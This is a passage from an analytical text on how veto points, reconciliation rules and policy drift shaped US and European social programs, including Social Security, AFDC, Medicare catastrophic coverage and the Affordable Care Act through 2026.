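Feedback can also be financial. Leaving a pay-as-you-go pension, in which contributions go straight to current retirees, requires the double payment that Pierson described. Suppose contributions of 12 percent of wages exactly cover current pensions. If workers move 4 points of that into their own accounts, a third of the money for current retirees disappears immediately. The government must then borrow it, raise other taxes or cut current pensions. The gap lasts for decades, until most of those who earned pensions under the old rules have died.

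The age of a program therefore matters. SERPS was about ten years old when Fowler tried to end it, and few people had yet earned much from it. Even so, the finance ministry and employers came to oppose abolition because of the double cost. Pierson considers the immaturity of SERPS the main reason Britain could change its earnings-related pension more than Germany, Sweden or the United States could.

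### Bush's private accounts

Bush made private accounts a priority after he won reelection in 2004. He proposed letting workers under 55 put up to 4 percentage points of the 12.4 percent payroll tax into accounts they owned, in exchange for a smaller public pension later. People 55 or older would keep their benefits unchanged. Exempting them reduced the number of immediate losers but did nothing about the double payment. The plan relied on borrowing to cover the missing contributions.

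Republicans held 55 seats in the Senate and a clear majority in the House. Congress's budget rules exclude Social Security from reconciliation, so Bush needed 60 senators, including at least five from outside his party. The Democrats stayed united against him. Republicans also had only a two-seat majority on the Senate Finance Committee, and one Republican member, Olympia Snowe, opposed the accounts, so without her they could only tie. Bush spent months traveling the country to promote the plan while support for it in polls fell, and neither chamber ever voted on it.

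The filibuster would probably have been enough to stop the plan, but it doesn't fully explain why the House never voted, since a simple majority could have passed a bill there. House members had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for a bill that would fail in the Senate, so the 60-vote rule may have protected Social Security in the House too. But Republicans in Congress often hold votes on bills that can't pass when they think the votes will help them, and they evidently thought a vote on this plan would hurt them.

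### Later tests

The first serious challenge to Pierson's findings concerned what he had measured. In *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*, Korpi and Palme (2003) collected data on people's legal rights to benefits in 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. They found that these rights had declined after a long period of growth, with significant cuts in several countries. They also found that which parties governed still mattered after accounting for veto points, the economy and globalization.

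Allan and Scruggs (2004), in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies*, measured replacement rates (the share of lost pay that a benefit covers) for unemployment and sickness insurance in 18 countries from 1975 to 1999, and found considerably more cutting than earlier studies had. Pierson had cited figures for 20 countries showing that unemployment replacement rates in 1991 were mostly above their 1970s or 1980s averages. The newer results are a good reason to doubt that the whole welfare state was as stable as he thought. They are weaker evidence about pensions, because unemployment and sickness benefits have fewer permanent recipients to defend them.

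Däubler writes in *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* that neither study found a clear effect of veto players on cuts. He points out that such studies usually count veto points without measuring what their holders want. He instead followed individual bills on social benefits in Belgium, Germany and Britain from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Bills from governing parties' members of parliament took longer when the coalition had more parties, when those parties were further apart, or when the opposition controlled a second chamber whose approval was necessary. None of these conditions delayed cabinet bills, 96 percent of which passed.

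Däubler's explanation is that cabinets settle their disputes before they introduce a bill and don't propose bills they expect to lose. If he is right, a count of defeated bills will understate the influence of veto players. Such a count would omit Bush's proposed Social Security accounts, for example, because they never came to a vote.

Germany and Austria provide better evidence that veto players limit the size of cuts. Busemeyer's *Pension Reform in Germany and Austria* compares the two because their parties and pension systems were similar, but the German government also had to win over a second chamber representing the states. Germany's 2001 reform lowered the standard pension from 70 to 67 percent of average net earnings by 2030. Austria's 2003 reform, which the government passed against strong union opposition, based pensions on 40 years of earnings instead of the best 15 and could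 eventually cut them by up to 10 percent. But Austria also had more to cut, since its pensions started at a more generous level and ended near Germany's. And the German reform added subsidized private pensions, which may change the system more in the long run.

Sweden's 1994 pension reform is hard to explain by counting veto players. Jochem (2003), in *Veto Players or Veto Points?*, notes that Sweden had four by Tsebelis's method, one for each party in the coalition, which is more than Germany ever had. Yet the reform was among the most radical of its decade. It based pensions on contributions over a whole career instead of the best 15 years, and put 2 percentage points of the 18.5 percent contribution rate into invested funds.

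The method also leaves out the Social Democrats, the party that mattered most. The coalition had no majority in parliament and relied on their votes. They accepted changes that their own members and the unions disliked because, Jochem argues, they wanted to hold the political center and return to power. He prefers Immergut's approach because it starts with where a government could lose a vote and who could defeat it. This explains the Swedish case well, but mostly after the fact, since it gives no general rule for predicting when a party will give up what it wants on pensions in order to govern.

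Pierson, writing soon after the Swedish law passed, thought it left the pension system's basic principles unchanged. Jochem describes it as a decisive break with the old earnings-related scheme. The law's new benefit rules arguably meet Pierson's own test for structural change. If so, Sweden had restructured its public pension by broad agreement, contrary to Pierson's finding that none of his four countries had restructured theirs.

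### How much veto points explain

Social Security survived mostly because it was popular. Reagan's plan would have failed under almost any rules, because none of the 96 senators who voted was willing to defend it. As the absorption rule implies, the number of veto players matters little when they all want to keep a program. In 2005 Bush faced both the 60-vote rule and public opposition, and either might have been enough to stop him.

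Veto points probably matter more for cuts that voters don't notice, because retirees are much less likely to organize against a formula than against a smaller check. Thatcher's change to the annual increase in the basic pension caused far less trouble than her ideas for the health service, although it cost retirees a great deal of money over time. She needed only a parliamentary majority for it. Congress has linked Social Security pensions to prices since the 1970s, and a president who wanted a less generous formula would need the House, 60 senators and probably some members of the other party to share the blame.

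Outcomes often differed more between programs than between countries. Pierson observed that the fates of British public housing and the British health service differed more than those of the same kind of program in different countries. Both programs faced the same government and Parliament, so the number of veto points cannot explain why public housing shrank and the health service survived.

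## Two repeals: Medicare catastrophic coverage in 1989 and family welfare in 1996

Congress sometimes abolishes a large social program even with every veto point in place. In 1988 it expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for elderly and disabled people, and in 1989 it repealed the expansion. In 1996 it ended Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which had paid cash to poor families since 1935. Both repeals needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, and both passed by wide margins.

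### A surtax on retirees

Before 1988, Medicare paid for a limited number of hospital days, did not cap patients' share of doctors' bills, and covered very few prescription drugs outside the hospital. The Reagan administration proposed a modest expansion. Congress more than doubled it and passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by 328 votes to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate, as California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was Catastrophic* recounts.

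The administration had wanted Medicare's enrollees to pay for the new benefits through a flat monthly premium. Congress agreed that enrollees should pay but charged the better-off more. *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*, written for the Congressional Budget Office by Christensen and Kasten (1988), sets out the terms. A premium starting at $4 a month would cover 37 percent of the cost. The rest would come from a surtax equal to 15 percent of an enrollee's federal income tax in 1989, rising to 28 percent in 1993. A single retiree who owed $2,000 in income tax for 1989 would pay another $300. The maximum surtax that year was $800, or $1,600 for a couple.

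By their estimate, 64 percent of enrollees would owe no surtax in 1989 and only 5 percent would owe the maximum. But 62 percent already had private "medigap" insurance for most of the costs that Medicare left to them, and former employers paid at least part of the premium for about a third of these people. The act offered people with medigap insurance little that was new. The very small group of patients who had extremely long hospital stays and no other insurance would gain the most, saving more than $6,500 each on average. High-income enrollees would pay more for the new benefits than they could expect to get back, although Medicare as a whole would still subsidize them.

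The charges also began before most of the benefits. Unlimited hospital care began in January 1989, but the cap on doctors' bills was due to start in 1990 and general drug coverage in 1991. Medicare would at first pay only half of a patient's drug costs above the first $600, rising to 80 percent in 1993. The surtax, however, applied to the whole of 1989. By Christensen and Kasten's figures, the premium and surtax for that year would have raised nearly $5 billion, more than twice the cost of the benefits available that year. Because the act had to pay for itself, the government needed to collect money before the expensive benefits began, but retirees saw a new tax in return for hospital days that few of them would ever use. Fewer than about 500,000 Medicare patients a year stayed in the hospital for more than 60 days.

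### Why the Senate gave way

In October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Acts on Protests by Elderly, Votes Repeal of Catastrophic Health Insurance*. The Senate voted 99 to 0 for a plan that dropped the surtax but kept the unlimited hospital care and some other benefits. This plan was affordable because the flat premium alone would pay for the benefits already in effect, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, had pointed out in *The Medicare Tax Revolt of 1989*.

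The House refused to compromise, and the Senate's negotiators gave in just after midnight during the last days of the session. The Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Agree to Catastrophic Care’s Repeal* reported that Senator John McCain threatened a filibuster and that Bob Dole, the Republican leader, backed him. Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 365* records that the House reaffirmed its position on November 21 by 352 to 63. Congress completed the repeal before dawn the next day, and the repeal took effect on December 13, seventeen months after the original act.

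McCain's threat was weak because a filibuster can only preserve the status quo. Here that meant keeping the whole act, including the surtax, which would fall due in April and which the Senate had just voted 99 to 0 to remove. If most senators preferred full repeal to keeping the whole act, the House could get full repeal by refusing to pass anything else.

Repeal also left some worse off. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Benefit Repeal to Boost Costs for Some* (1989) cited a federal estimate that repeal would raise medigap premiums by 15.4 percent, and reported that state governments would have to spend at least $500 million more on care for the poor. People who had already paid any of the surtax got a refund.

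Congress repealed only the Medicare part of the act. It left in place a change to Medicaid, the health program for poor people, that let the husband or wife of a nursing-home patient keep more of the couple's income and savings. Federal and state governments paid for this change out of general funds, so no group of retirees received a separate bill for it.

### What AFDC guaranteed

AFDC came from the same 1935 law as Social Security. States ran it, decided how much income a family needed, and set benefit levels. The federal government paid 50 to about 80 percent of benefit costs, according to ASPE, the policy research office of the federal health department.

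AFDC was an entitlement, meaning that a family that met its state's rules had a legal right to the money and could demand a hearing if the state refused its claim. The federal contribution had no ceiling, so it rose automatically when more families qualified. States could keep benefits very low, but they could not stop paying eligible families when the year's budget ran out.

In 1939 Congress added benefits for widows and their children to Social Security. This took the recipients whom the public found most sympathetic out of the older family welfare program, which increasingly served mothers whose children's fathers were alive but absent. A growing share of its recipients were Black. The Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2025) dates the program's status as one of the most controversial in social policy mainly to the late 1960s,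 when the number of recipients first rose sharply.

Replacing AFDC still took decades. In 1969 President Nixon proposed replacing it with a guaranteed income for families, and Congress considered similar plans in the 1970s, but none became law. Congress narrowed eligibility in 1981 and added job training and child care in 1988. Federal officials also began to waive AFDC's rules so that states could experiment. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) cites Steven Teles's finding that Republican administrations used these waivers to make changes that the left could have blocked in Congress.

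### Two vetoes and a signature

The number of families on AFDC reached a record 5.1 million in March 1994. Bill Clinton had campaigned in 1992 on ending "welfare as we know it," and his plan included work requirements and time limits. The Republicans who took control of Congress after the 1994 elections wanted to go further and replace the entitlement with a block grant, a fixed sum that each state could spend largely as it chose.

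The Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026), named for the initials of the 1996 law, describes the three bills. The first was part of a 1995 budget package, which Clinton vetoed, citing its changes to Medicare, Medicaid, child nutrition and a tax credit for low-paid workers. Congress then sent him a slightly modified version of the welfare measures as a separate bill, which he vetoed in January 1996. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1996), Clinton called the existing system broken and agreed that it had to end, but objected that the bill did too little to move people into work. The next day a speaker in the Senate blamed him for the survival of a failed system, according to the Congressional Record (1996).

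The third bill met some of Clinton's objections. The Senate passed its version by 74 to 24 in July, according to the Social Security Administration's *1996 Welfare Amendments*. The final text passed the Senate by 78 to 21 and the House by 328 to 101. Clinton signed it on August 22, less than three months before he stood for reelection.

The vetoes improved the terms but did not protect AFDC, because Clinton did not want to keep it either. In the earlier spatial model, the program lay outside the gridlock interval, since every player whose consent was needed preferred some version of the replacement. Republicans passed the bill under reconciliation, which rules out a filibuster, but the 78 senators who voted for it could have ended one anyway. If Clinton had vetoed the third bill and nobody had changed sides, both chambers would have had the two-thirds needed to override him. Some Democrats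 might have changed sides to support him, but he would have been asking them to defend an unpopular program just before an election.

State governments might have lobbied hardest against losing open-ended federal money, but the law's funding formula gave them less reason to object. It based each state's fixed grant on the state's highest federal funding between 1992 and 1995. Because caseloads had already begun to fall, the grant at first gave states more federal money per family. States would be worse off only later, when inflation eroded the grant or a recession raised caseloads.

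The new program, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), does not entitle individuals to aid. Except in hardship cases, states may not use federal money to support an adult's family for more than five years in total. They can spend the grant on many things besides cash aid.

### Losing value without a vote

AFDC benefits had been losing value long before Congress ended the program. Federal law did not require benefits to rise with prices, so a state could cut their real value every year by leaving them unchanged. The average monthly benefit per family fell 47 percent between 1970 and 1995, from $713 to $377 in 1995 dollars, according to figures the Government Printing Office published for Congress in 1996.

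Part of this fall reflects smaller families. The average number of recipients per case dropped from 3.9 to 2.9 during the 1970s, while the benefit per person hardly changed, as ASPE notes. In the 1990s, however, the real benefit per person fell by 20 percent in six years. A state's maximum benefit, which does not depend on average family size, also declined. In the median state, it lost 45 percent of its purchasing power between 1981 and 2013, a period that covers both AFDC and TANF, according to the Congressional Research Service.

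These losses are examples of drift. Congress then built the same weakness into the federal side of TANF. The basic grant has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996. Inflation had cut its value by 49 percent by 2024, and the Congressional Research Service now puts the loss at half. Even moderate inflation can do this, since prices that rise by an average of 2.5 percent a year halve the value of a fixed sum in about 28 years. The grant is also not adjusted for population, so states where the number of poor children has grown have lost more.

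The original funding ran out in 2002, and Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to December 31, 2026. Each extension gave lawmakers a chance to raise the grant. They passed temporary additions during the recession of 2009 and the pandemic but left the basic amount unchanged.

Cash aid has fallen much further than the grant. CLASP (2026), an antipoverty group, reports that basic cash assistance fell from 71 percent of federal and state TANF spending in 1997 to 21.8 percent in 2024, or from nearly $28 billion to $8.4 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2023, 21 of every 100 poor families with children received cash assistance, down from 68 in 1996, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress, States Have Eroded TANF Programs for 30 Years*.

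Drift can't explain all of that. The 1996 law introduced the time limit and rewarded states for reducing their caseloads, and states chose to spend the money they saved on child care, tax credits and other programs. They also held almost $8 billion in unused grants at the end of 2024, so inflation alone probably didn't force them to cut cash aid.

### How veto points encourage drift

Hacker, a political scientist then at Yale, argued that Pierson and others had found little retrenchment partly because they looked for it in votes to cut programs. Opponents don't need such votes if a program will weaken as conditions change. They only have to block the bills that would update it, which is easy in a system with many veto points.

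Hacker's main example is a 1974 law on employee benefits. A clause that few people noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid workers' medical claims directly instead of buying insurance. Large employers switched to such plans. When states later tried to widen health coverage, the exemption hindered them, and employers only had to keep Congress from revising it. Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66 to 54 percent. Rising medical costs drove much of the decline, as Hacker says, but the blocked revisions help explain why government didn't respond.

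Hacker's argument is weakened by the difficulty of telling drift from a policy that people no longer want to maintain. He accepts that some drift is inadvertent and that governments need not answer every new risk. His case is strongest where supporters proposed an update and opponents stopped it, so it fits TANF's grant better than AFDC's benefits. A state legislature and governor could raise AFDC benefits without federal consent, yet most states let them fall behind prices. Recipients in those states had too little influence to prevent this, and extra veto points in Congress contributed little.

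When a benefit is indexed, as Social Security is, veto points can protect its value as well as its legal text. The computing thresholds in some AI laws are fixed numbers, like the TANF grant, and may cover fewer of the most capable models as training becomes more efficient.

### Predicting the form of change

Hacker went on to classify policy change by how hard it is to pass new legislation and how easily people can use an existing policy for new purposes. Mahoney and Thelen adapted his scheme in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. Their conditions are how strong the defenders' veto is and how much discretion a rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it. The table compares their predictions with his.

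| Veto power | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Layering | Drift |
| Strong | High | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak | Low | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak | High | Conversion | Revision |

Layering means adding new rules beside the old ones, such as tax breaks for private retirement accounts alongside Social Security. Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. Displacement means replacing the old rules with new ones. Hacker's "revision" covers reform, replacement and abolition, and his example is the 1996 welfare law.

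The two schemes disagree in every row, and they put drift on opposite sides of the discretion scale. Hacker has in mind a precise formula that nobody can adapt, so it stays the same while the world changes. Mahoney and Thelen have in mind officials who neglect a rule and let a gap open between it and its enforcement. They mention US workplace safety law, whose effect has varied greatly with how vigorously each administration enforced it. In their account, a veto does little to stop drift, because a rule's defenders must act to keep it effective.

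TANF fits Hacker's version better. No official can adjust the size of the grant, and it drifted. States have wide discretion over how to spend it, and they moved the money from cash aid to other uses, which is conversion. The Medicare act fits Mahoney and Thelen's version. It left little discretion, few people were prepared to defend all of it, and Congress repealed it outright. Hacker's scheme would predict layering, although he also counts strong supporters as an obstacle to conversion, and the act had few of them.

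Both schemes require judging how strong veto power is in a particular case, which the constitution doesn't settle. The United States had the same formal veto points when Bush's accounts failed as when AFDC ended. Mahoney and Thelen allow for this by saying an actor may have a strong veto over one institution and a weak one over another. But if the only evidence of a weak veto is that the program disappeared, the prediction is circular. The players' positions have to be identified using evidence from before the outcome, such as Clinton's promise in 1992.

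### Age, constituency and the timing of costs

AFDC was 61 years old when it ended, so age alone does not protect a program. Unlike a public pension, AFDC paid families for the current month and owed them nothing for later years. Congress could therefore end it without the double cost that had made Thatcher's ministers retreat over SERPS. The Medicare act had also created few long-term commitments, because its largest benefits had not begun.

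The number of beneficiaries mattered less than their political strength. AFDC had 14.1 million recipients in 1993, but Hacker describes them as fragmented and politically demobilized, and they could not unite to defend the program. Medicare's 33 million enrollees were among the best organized groups in the country, and their organization helped get the 1988 act repealed. Representative Henry Waxman, who regretted the loss of the benefits, acknowledged that repeal came as a relief to many groups representing the elderly (Waxman 1989, *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better*).

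Timing probably determined whether Congress amended the Medicare act or repealed it. The Senate tried to save hospital and nursing benefits that patients were already using, and was more willing to give up those that had not started. The benefits in use were also the cheapest to keep, so it is impossible to tell from the votes which consideration mattered more. Congress did not add general drug coverage to Medicare again until 2003, and that time it paid most of the cost from general revenue and charged retirees no surtax.

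## The Affordable Care Act: failed repeal in 2017, cuts in 2025

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010, often called Obamacare, expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults. It created marketplaces where people buy private insurance with tax credits that lower their premiums, and it charged most people a penalty if they went without coverage. Under the law, insurers can no longer refuse people with existing illnesses and must cover a list of essential benefits.

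No Republican voted for the final law. In December 2009 Democrats and their allies had exactly the 60 senators they needed to end debate. They lost a seat the next month, so the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, and Congress then amended it through reconciliation. Repealing the whole law would again take the House, 60 senators and the president, and Republicans have not had 60 senators at any time since.

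### The votes of 2017

In 2017 Republicans held the White House, the House and 52 Senate seats. They chose reconciliation, so a bill needed only 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The House passed its bill in May by 217 to 213. The bill would have capped federal Medicaid spending per person, phased out the extra federal money for the Medicaid expansion and replaced the ACA's tax credits with credits based mainly on age.

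The Senate voted on three versions of its own in the last week of July. It rejected a full replacement by 43 to 57 and then a repeal without one by 45 to 55, according to Becker's Spine Review. Nine Republicans opposed the replacement and seven opposed plain repeal, according to a list by the law firm Baker Donelson. The nine included conservatives such as Rand Paul and Mike Lee, who thought the replacement kept too much of the ACA, while most of the seven were moderates. Thirteen of the 52 Republicans voted against at least one of the two bills, but only three voted against both.

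Republican leaders then wrote an eight-page "skinny" bill, mainly to end the mandate to have insurance, and released it a few hours before the vote. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would leave 15 million more people uninsured the next year and raise premiums by about 20 percent for people who buy their own insurance (cited in Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2017). Leaders presented the bill as a way to start negotiations with the House. It failed 49 to 51 when John McCain, Lisa Murkowski and Susan Collins joined the Democrats in voting against it (PBS News, *Senate defeats 'skinny repeal' of Affordable Care Act*, 2017).

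In 2017, Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, and reconciliation let them avoid a filibuster. Repeal still needed a House majority, 50 senators and the president's approval. Nearly every Republican senator preferred some other policy to the ACA, but no single bill had 50 votes.

Congress had already passed a similar repeal bill, also by reconciliation. The Senate approved it in December 2015, the House cleared it in January 2016, and President Obama vetoed it two days later. Six of the seven Republicans who opposed plain repeal in 2017 had voted for the earlier bill, when a veto was certain. Legislators who expect someone else to stop a bill can vote for it at no risk, so removing a veto point may make the remaining players more cautious. Multiplying the separate probabilities of a bill passing each veto point misses this dependence.

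### What reconciliation can change

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, which the president does not sign. The resolution directs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The Senate limits debate on the resulting bill, so senators cannot filibuster it.

By the mid-1980s, committees were putting unrelated measures into reconciliation bills to avoid a filibuster. Senator Robert Byrd complained that one bill contained 122 of them, and the Senate adopted what became known as the Byrd rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists the rule's six tests. A provision fails if it doesn't change spending or revenue, or if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to its other effects. Another test excludes changes to Social Security, which kept Bush's private accounts out of reconciliation. A provision also fails if it would add to deficits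 after the years the bill covers, unless other provisions offset the cost.

The rule applies only if a senator objects to a provision. If the presiding officer agrees with the objection, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill goes forward. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what the rule allows, and committees usually revise their drafts beforehand to follow that advice.

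In 2017 the Byrd rule kept Republicans from changing several insurance regulations by simple majority. They wanted to replace the mandate by making people who had gone more than 63 days without coverage wait six months for benefits. The parliamentarian found that this broke the rule, according to Roll Call's *Parts of Senate GOP Health Care Bill Break Rules, Parliamentarian Says* (2017). Democrats on the Senate HELP Committee published a later ruling that letting states waive the essential benefits would also need 60 votes. Congress could therefore cut the ACA's subsidies by simple majority, but repealing most of its rules for insurers would take 60 votes in the Senate. A federal law requiring AI developers to report accidents would have similar protection, since repealing it would hardly affect the budget.

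But the boundary is a matter of judgment. A rule about who can receive a benefit usually counts as budgetary, so a work requirement for Medicaid can pass by simple majority even though its supporters also want to change how people behave. The parliamentarian's advice also isn't binding. If the presiding officer ignored it, opponents would need 60 votes to overturn the ruling, so the protection depends partly on the majority being willing to follow custom.

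That December, Republicans did reduce the mandate's penalty to zero, starting in 2019, in a tax law that also passed by reconciliation. The law kept the requirement to have insurance. Collins and Murkowski, who had helped defeat the skinny bill five months earlier, voted for it. This time the change was one item in a large tax cut that almost every Republican wanted. The change did less damage than the forecasts had suggested, and marketplace sign-ups barely fell over the next two years.

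### The courts and the states

Texas and other states then sued, arguing that a mandate without a penalty was unconstitutional and that the rest of the ACA had to be struck down with it. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the challengers had not shown that the unenforceable mandate harmed them.

The Court had already changed the law much more in 2012. It upheld the mandate's penalty as a tax by five votes to four, but seven justices found that Congress could not threaten to take away existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the program. Congress had expected every state to cover adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty line, but the ruling let each state decide whether to do so.

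Only about half the states expanded Medicaid when federal money became available in January 2014, even though the federal government paid the full cost at first and 90 percent later. By 2025, 40 states and the District of Columbia had expanded it. Voters in seven states approved expansion through ballot measures, mostly after their legislatures or governors had refused. Supporters in these states used the referendum to get around elected officials who blocked expansion, whereas opponents in Switzerland had used it to block health insurance.

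Expansion also gave some Republican senators a reason to defend part of the law. Five of the seven who voted against plain repeal in 2017 represented states that had expanded Medicaid. But Mitch McConnell, who led the repeal effort, also represented an expansion state, so a state's choice didn't determine its senators' votes.

### The 2025 budget law

Republicans won control of the White House and both chambers again in 2024. Their 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, combined tax cuts with savings from Medicaid and the marketplaces. The Senate split 50 to 50 on July 1 and Vice President Vance broke the tie, as the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025) records. The House approved the bill 218 to 214. No Democrat in either chamber voted for it. President Trump signed it on July 4.

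The 2025 law's largest health saving comes from a work requirement for adults covered by the Medicaid expansion, who must generally show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. The American Hospital Association (2025) reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that this would reduce federal spending by $325.6 billion over ten years. Another $191.1 billion comes from limits on the taxes that states charge hospitals and other providers. States use this revenue to claim more federal matching money, so the limits leave them with less to spend on Medicaid.

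The Congressional Budget Office expects the 2025 reconciliation law to leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034 than if it had not passed. KFF's *How Will the 2025 Reconciliation Law Affect the Uninsured Rate* attributes 7.5 million of them to Medicaid changes and 2.1 million to marketplace changes. Georgetown CCF's *New CBO Health Coverage Estimates of Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025) gives estimates of 1.3 million for 2026 and 5.2 million for 2027, when the work requirement applies nationwide.

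The Byrd rule also limited this bill. The parliamentarian rejected a penalty for states that covered undocumented immigrants. According to MedTech Dive, the penalty's removal accounts for most of the 1.8 million drop in the estimate of newly uninsured people. The Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from the same bill by an ordinary vote.

Three Republican senators voted against their party in 2025, as three had in 2017. The Partnership to End Addiction listed them as Collins, Rand Paul and Thom Tillis. Republicans now had 53 seats, up from 52 in 2017. With one more seat in 2017 and the same three defections, the skinny bill would have reached a tie and passed. This assumes that senators would have voted the same way, which is uncertain when one vote decides the outcome.

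The bills also differed. Republicans did not present the 2025 law as a repeal of the ACA, and rejecting it would have let large tax cuts from 2017 expire. Their leaders raised a fund for rural hospitals to $50 billion while seeking votes. They also scheduled the work requirement to begin nationwide after the 2026 midterm elections, which made it harder for voters to connect any loss of coverage with the law before they voted.

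### The subsidies that expired

The ACA's original tax credits have no end date, but they go only to people with incomes up to four times the poverty line. In 2021 Democrats made the credits larger and extended them to people above that limit. This expansion first applied for two years, and a 2022 law extended it through 2025 (Congressional Budget Office, 2025). Both laws passed by reconciliation without Republican votes. The enhanced credits thus had a sunset clause, meaning they would end on a set date unless Congress renewed them. The budget office estimates that letting them expire would leave 4.2 million more people uninsured in 2034 than making them permanent would.

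Only supporters of extending the enhanced premium subsidies needed to pass legislation, and Republican leaders left an extension out of the 2025 budget law. Democrats then refused to support a government funding bill without one, which led to a shutdown of more than a month, but they ended the shutdown with only the promise of a Senate vote.

On December 11, 2025, the Senate voted on a Democratic bill to extend the credits for three years and a Republican bill to replace them with payments into health savings accounts. The Fiscal Times' *Senate Rejects Dueling Healthcare Plans With Obamacare Subsidies on the Line* (2025) put the cost of the Democratic plan at about $83 billion. Each bill won 51 votes to 48 but failed because it needed 60, according to the American Hospital Association's *Dueling Senate bills to address health care affordability fail to pass*. The credits expired three weeks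 later.

In mid-December a few House Republicans had signed a discharge petition, which lets a majority of members force a vote that the Speaker doesn't want. On January 8, 2026, the House passed a three-year extension of the credits by 230 to 196, with 17 Republicans in favor, as WYSU's *House votes to renew ACA subsidies* (2026) reported. The petition bypassed the Speaker's control of the agenda, but senators had no equivalent way around their chamber's 60-vote rule. Senate negotiations collapsed within weeks, partly over whether subsidized plans could cover abortion, according to KFF Health News' *Senate Efforts To Revive ACA Subsidies ‘Effectively Over,’ Snubbing Millions*. Congress has not restored the credits.

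### Enrollment in 2026

CMS, the agency that runs the federal marketplace, counted 23.1 million sign-ups for 2026, only 5 percent fewer than for 2025. That count includes people the marketplaces re-enrolled automatically, many of whom never paid. By February, 19.2 million people had active coverage, 13 percent fewer than the 22.1 million a year earlier.

The federal health department, HHS, attributes the decline to its campaign against improper enrollment, which it says affected 2.9 million people. That is almost exactly the size of the decline, but the figure includes people who lost a subsidy they didn't qualify for and may have kept their plans. KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) points instead to double- or triple-digit percentage increases in what many people had to pay.

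State figures help somewhat in choosing between the explanations. Enrollment fell by 15 percent in the federal marketplace but only 6 percent in states that run their own platforms, according to KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026). Either explanation could account for this gap, because some of those states replaced part of the lost subsidy, and improper enrollment had been mostly a problem on the federal platform. New Mexico provides better evidence, since it used its own money to replace the enhanced credits in full and was the only state where enrollment did not fall. One state can't settle the matter, but this suggests that price was a large part of the cause.

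The decline may continue. Stonehill (2026), in *Obamacare Enrollment Falls by Nearly 3 Million in One Year*, quotes a KFF projection that average enrollment could fall to 17.5 million by the end of the year. Hussein (2026), in *What to know about the Affordable Care Act's open enrollment period*, reported that marketplace premiums will rise by another 13 percent on average in 2027.

### Whether the law was resilient

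| Part of the ACA | Senate votes needed to remove it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for insurers | 60 | Largely in force |
| Mandate penalty | Simple majority | Zero since 2019 |
| Medicaid expansion | Simple majority | In force in most states, with a work requirement and less federal money |
| Original tax credits | Simple majority | In force, with tighter eligibility |
| Enhanced tax credits | None after 2025 | Expired |

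The parts that needed 60 Senate votes to repeal fared best, as a count of veto points predicts. The original credits and the Medicaid expansion also survived, although Congress could have abolished either by simple majority. They survived more because of the number of people who rely on them and Republicans' failure to agree on a replacement than because of veto points.

By Pierson's standard, the ACA has probably not undergone structural change. Someone who meets Medicaid's rules still has a legal right to coverage, and federal spending still rises when more people qualify. The cap in the 2017 House bill would have moved Medicaid partway toward the fixed grant that replaced AFDC, but the 2025 law did not include the cap. Pierson's test also covers eligibility changes drastic enough to create a different program, and it is harder to judge whether that has happened before the work requirement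 has taken full effect.

The case for the Affordable Care Act's resilience is weaker when the Act is judged by coverage, because a program can keep its framework and still lose much of what it was created to do. The number of uninsured Americans fell by about 20 million between 2010 and 2016. The 2025 law and the end of the enhanced credits would together add more than 14 million uninsured people by 2034, according to Congressional Budget Office projections.

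The cuts are now the status quo, so veto points protect them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and plan early votes to reverse the Medicaid cuts and restore the enhanced credits. *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (Freking, 2026) identifies the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a presidential veto as the obstacles. Democrats could avoid the 60-vote threshold by using reconciliation themselves, since both aims concern spending and taxes, but the president could still veto the bill.

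Trump has sent mixed signals about using his veto. On election night he posted a picture of a red hat that read "VETO", but he also told an interviewer that he didn't want to spend two years vetoing everything (Armour and Seitz, 2026, *Democrats’ Election Rout Is Poised To Dramatically Reorder Federal Health Policy*). If he vetoes a repeal, Democrats will need two-thirds of both chambers to undo the 2025 law, which passed the Senate on a tie-breaking vote.

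## How often federal programs, agencies, laws and executive orders are ended

Social Security, AFDC and the Affordable Care Act are well known partly because politicians fought over them, so they are a poor guide to how often policies end. Several political scientists have instead taken hundreds or thousands of cases and counted how many ended.

### Federal agencies

In a 1976 book, Herbert Kaufman asked whether government organizations are immortal and concluded that they nearly are. He compared the agencies inside the federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 had disappeared, about 15 percent of the 1923 agencies.

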